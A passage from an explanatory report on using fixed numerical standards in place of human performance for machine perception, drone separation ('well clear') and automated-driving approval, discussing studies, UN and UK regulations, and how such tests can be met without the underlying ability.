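People could still recognise cars in extremely blurred pictures, but random changes of colour misled them much sooner. The thresholds barely changed when the researchers used different pictures from the same collection, but they did change with a different collection. With smaller, blurrier pictures, the accuracy threshold for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61, so a buyer can't apply a threshold from one camera to another. For brightness, the paper's table has 0.87 twice, while a worked example in the text has 0.8 and 0.86, so a contract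 would have to specify which values apply.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image-recognition models, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Changing the contrast caused the largest drop, with one model's accuracy falling from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent. Another model ranked second for accuracy on compressed pictures but last for consistency. The researchers weren't surprised, since nobody had trained the models on the full range of changes that people tolerate.

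No model passed, partly because the rule has no non-inferiority margin. ResNet50, a widely used model, was right on 99.53 per cent of the original pictures and 99.08 per cent of the pictures with random specks, a loss of 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61 points. To pass at 95 per cent confidence with the same standard error, it would have had to do about 1 point better on the speckled pictures than on the originals (1.645 × 0.61), which means a score above 100 per cent. With a margin of 1.5 points, it would have passed. Without one, it failed along with a model that lost 8 points.

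The rule also judges the machine against its own performance on the original pictures. In an illustration in the paper, ResNet50 gets one of three original pictures right and a third of the brightened ones, so it satisfies the accuracy requirement. A program that answered "no car" to every picture would never change its answer or lose any accuracy. A buyer therefore needs a separate minimum accuracy for clear pictures, which the rule does not supply. A driver peering through a frosted windscreen also usually has longer than the fifth of a second the participants had, and may tolerate more frost than they did.

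Members of the same group later extended the method to 14 kinds of change and 7,718 people. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), Shen, Hu and colleagues found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier tests had shown. They also found that some kinds of change affect people in similar ways, so a buyer might need to pay for fewer human experiments.

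### From "see and avoid" to "well clear"

US aviation rules require pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft, and not to pass over, under or ahead of one that has the right of way unless they are "well clear" of it. The rules don't define "well clear". Pilots judge it by eye, and two pilots may judge it differently. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to do this, so regulators had to find a number for it.

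RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, published a numerical definition for larger uncrewed aircraft in 2017. An aircraft is no longer well clear if three things are true at once:

- the two aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally
- their heights differ by less than 450 feet
- they are within about 35 seconds of their closest approach, by a formula that also counts them as too close if they are already within 4,000 feet

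Researchers used simulated encounters to choose limits that an aircraft could cross with only a small chance of a near-collision. Existing practice also influenced the choice. An expert panel first recommended 700 feet of vertical separation, but aircraft routinely pass 500 feet apart, so a larger limit would have caused alerts during ordinary flights.

The time limit makes the required distance grow with speed. Two aircraft flying straight at each other with a combined speed of 100 knots stop being well clear at about 2.4 kilometres. At 300 knots the distance is about 5.7 kilometres. Many pilots would not yet have noticed a small aircraft that far away, so at this speed the numerical standard is stricter than what they could meet by eye.

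The numerical definition of "well clear" also changes with the equipment. Detecting a small aircraft several kilometres away takes a large radar, which smaller drones can't carry. Later standards therefore added a shorter distance, 2,200 feet horizontally, for aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and small drones have a separate definition of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. The distance a drone must keep thus depends partly on what its sensors can do, whereas a pilot's duty is the same in every case. The shorter distances may be safe, since small drones are slow and can turn quickly.

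In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Drones would give way to aircraft that broadcast their position but, away from airports and the busiest airspace, would generally have priority over crewed aircraft that don't. In those encounters, the proposal would shift part of the duty to avoid a collision back to the human pilot.

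### A careful driver in three numbers

Road regulators tried to model the human driver directly. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. These systems must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and a collision counts as preventable if a "competent and careful human driver" could have avoided it. An annex gives two computer models of that driver as guidance.

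In the first model, the driver notices another car cutting in once that car strays more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its own lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking force then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, close to an emergency stop. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away.

A tester can use these values to calculate which crashes a system has to prevent. Suppose the system is doing 60 kilometres an hour when a car doing 20 starts to move into its lane. The gap shrinks by 11.1 metres a second. It closes by 12.8 metres before the model brakes and by another 11.3 before the model has slowed to the other car's speed, so the model needs a gap of about 24 metres. If the gap was 25 metres, the system should have avoided the crash. At 23 metres the crash was unpreventable by this standard,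 although, according to the regulation, some systems can be expected to avoid such crashes anyway.

The arithmetic is easy to enforce, but it is a sound standard only if a careful driver really behaves like this. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked both models against 38 real near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving. In each case, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event on a computer and replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

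| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the volunteer, braked | Later in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked | Earlier in 28 of 38 events |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed when the other car moved across quickly. It reacts only to the car's position in the lane and always takes the same time to respond, whereas people seem to respond faster when the danger is more urgent. In the example above, a driver who braked half a second sooner would need about 18.5 metres to stop instead of 24. A system that crashed from a gap of 20 metres would still meet the standard, even though that driver would have stopped in time.

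The second model has the opposite fault. It brakes gently when it predicts a possible conflict and harder as the danger grows. But in five of the 38 events it braked more than two seconds before the volunteer, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. A regulator who relied on it might blame a system for crashes that no careful human could have prevented. Since the regulation allows guidance from either model, whether a crash counts as preventable could depend on which one is used.

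Thirty-eight events of one kind are a small sample, and all the volunteers avoided a crash, which could make them look better than drivers in general. That bias is probably slight, because only three of the 685 events originally selected were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average drivers, or slightly worse, than to careful ones. If so, the first model falls even further short of the driver it is supposed to represent.

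The annex covers three situations: a car cutting in, a car ahead leaving the lane and revealing a slower car, and a car ahead braking. The list is reasonable for a motorway without pedestrians or oncoming traffic, but would be far too short for a city.

### Britain keeps the words

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard for all self-driving vehicles but gives no numbers. It requires a "statement of safety principles" designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Using these vehicles must also make roads safer than they would otherwise be.

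The government published a draft for consultation in June 2026. The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that officials asked for evidence but received no clear definition of careful and competent driving. Most respondents described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, as did members of the public in workshops, so the draft describes behaviour too. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne quote one of the draft's ten principles, that vehicles should "be considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and others at risk, and find it weaker than the standard in the Act. The principle is also hard to test, because a supplier and an examiner can watch the same car pass the same cyclist and disagree about whether it was considerate.

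Officials expect that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible but unproven, since it infers safety from behaviour, as a driving test does. The Act provides a later check by requiring the government to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year. Crash comparisons such as Waymo's could supply data for that assessment, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

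The driving test could make the phrase "careful and competent driver" more precise. British agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework into a list of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the examiner training programme. The Dutch definition at least identifies real people whose driving a tester could measure.

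Industry seems content without numerical targets. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports principles based on behaviour instead, though the trade association also asks for more guidance on applying them. The consultation closed in September, and BIBA (2026), which represents insurance brokers, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

### The UN's newer rules

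The UN has since moved closer to the British approach. In June 2026 its vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving in general, which require performance to match or exceed that of a competent human driver, as UN News (2026) reported. The rules come in two versions, a global technical regulation (GTR 26) and UN Regulation 185, because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 can't come into force before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object in a formal notice of 30 July. If more than a fifth of them object, it won't come into force. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

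The new rules do not use fixed figures like the 0.4 and 0.75 seconds as a general test of safety. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the group's chairs told the forum that the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks.

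This leaves open who the competent and careful driver is. Britain proposed in May that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this standard, either with a model of a driver or with a description of behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the proposal, and a fuller version under the same title adds that manufacturers may combine approaches and that none is presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore measure their cars against different drivers. Each would have a reason to choose a driver its car can beat, and the approval authority would have to notice. The UN group submitted a guidance document for both sets of rules on 13 November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a second phase of work that runs into 2028.

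The older motorway regulation remains in use. Regulators probably changed their method more because the task was different than because the driver model had failed. They could list three dangerous situations for a car that stays in its lane on a motorway, but they would need thousands for a car that drives through a town. Many of those would involve judgements that nobody has measured in careful drivers, such as how long to wait for a hesitant pedestrian.

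### What the number leaves out

A fixed number can also go out of date. Regulation 157 originally limited systems to 60 kilometres an hour and now allows up to 130, but the example charts for its first driver model still stop at 60. Human performance changes too. If most new cars help their drivers brake, a careful driver in 2030 will avoid crashes that the model classifies as unpreventable. The buyer can keep the number fixed during each contract and measure people again before the next one.

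A machine can also meet the number without having the ability that the number stands for:

| Human ability | Fixed rule | How a machine could pass without the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a car in poor conditions | No loss of accuracy up to a stated visual change | It answers "no car" every time |
| Keeping clear of other aircraft | 4,000 feet, 450 feet and 35 seconds | It turns away from one aircraft towards a mast |
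| Driving carefully | Avoid the crashes that the driver model avoids | It brakes hard whenever a nearby car drifts, and the car behind hits it |

Each of these has a remedy, such as a minimum score on clear pictures or a limit on needless braking, but somebody has to think of it first. An easy way to find such gaps is to try the test on other candidates before any supplier takes it. People the buyer considers good at the job should pass, and a deliberately stupid program should fail. Olleja and colleagues in effect ran the first check on Regulation 157, and a program that always answers "no car" can be used for the second check on the image rule.

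### Which tasks allow it

A fixed numerical standard can best replace the human when the harm depends on a physical quantity that instruments can measure. A collision in the air depends on distance and time, whoever is flying, so once regulators have agreed on a safe distance, they no longer need to ask what a pilot would have done. Detecting vehicles from a fixed post is nearly as suitable, because a test team can count the vehicles and list the main kinds of weather. For tasks like these, the buyer may not need to measure human performance, except to check that the minimum the mission requires is realistic.

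A fixed numerical standard is harder to set for recognition tasks such as reading road signs. People supply the correct answers, their accuracy determines the required score, and each score holds only for similar images. A buyer can still set a fixed standard by measuring people's accuracy on images from its own cameras, adding a margin, and repeating the measurement when the cameras change.

A fixed numerical standard doesn't work for a task where competent people disagree about the result, such as writing an evacuation plan or deciding which casualty to treat first. A panel's average score could serve as the standard, but a different panel would produce a different score, and the buyer would have to bring people back to judge every new piece of work. A fixed standard also doesn't work for a job whose main value lies in handling what nobody foresaw. For example, a list of reaction times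 doesn't describe a driver's decision to slow down because a ball has rolled into the road.

Most jobs have some parts that can be specified in numbers and others that need human judgement to assess. A contract for a self-driving supply lorry could set numerical limits for braking distance and pedestrian detection rate, and have examiners ride along to judge how the lorry handles a blocked road or a confused cyclist. The buyer could then reject a lorry that can't stop in time without first debating its judgement.
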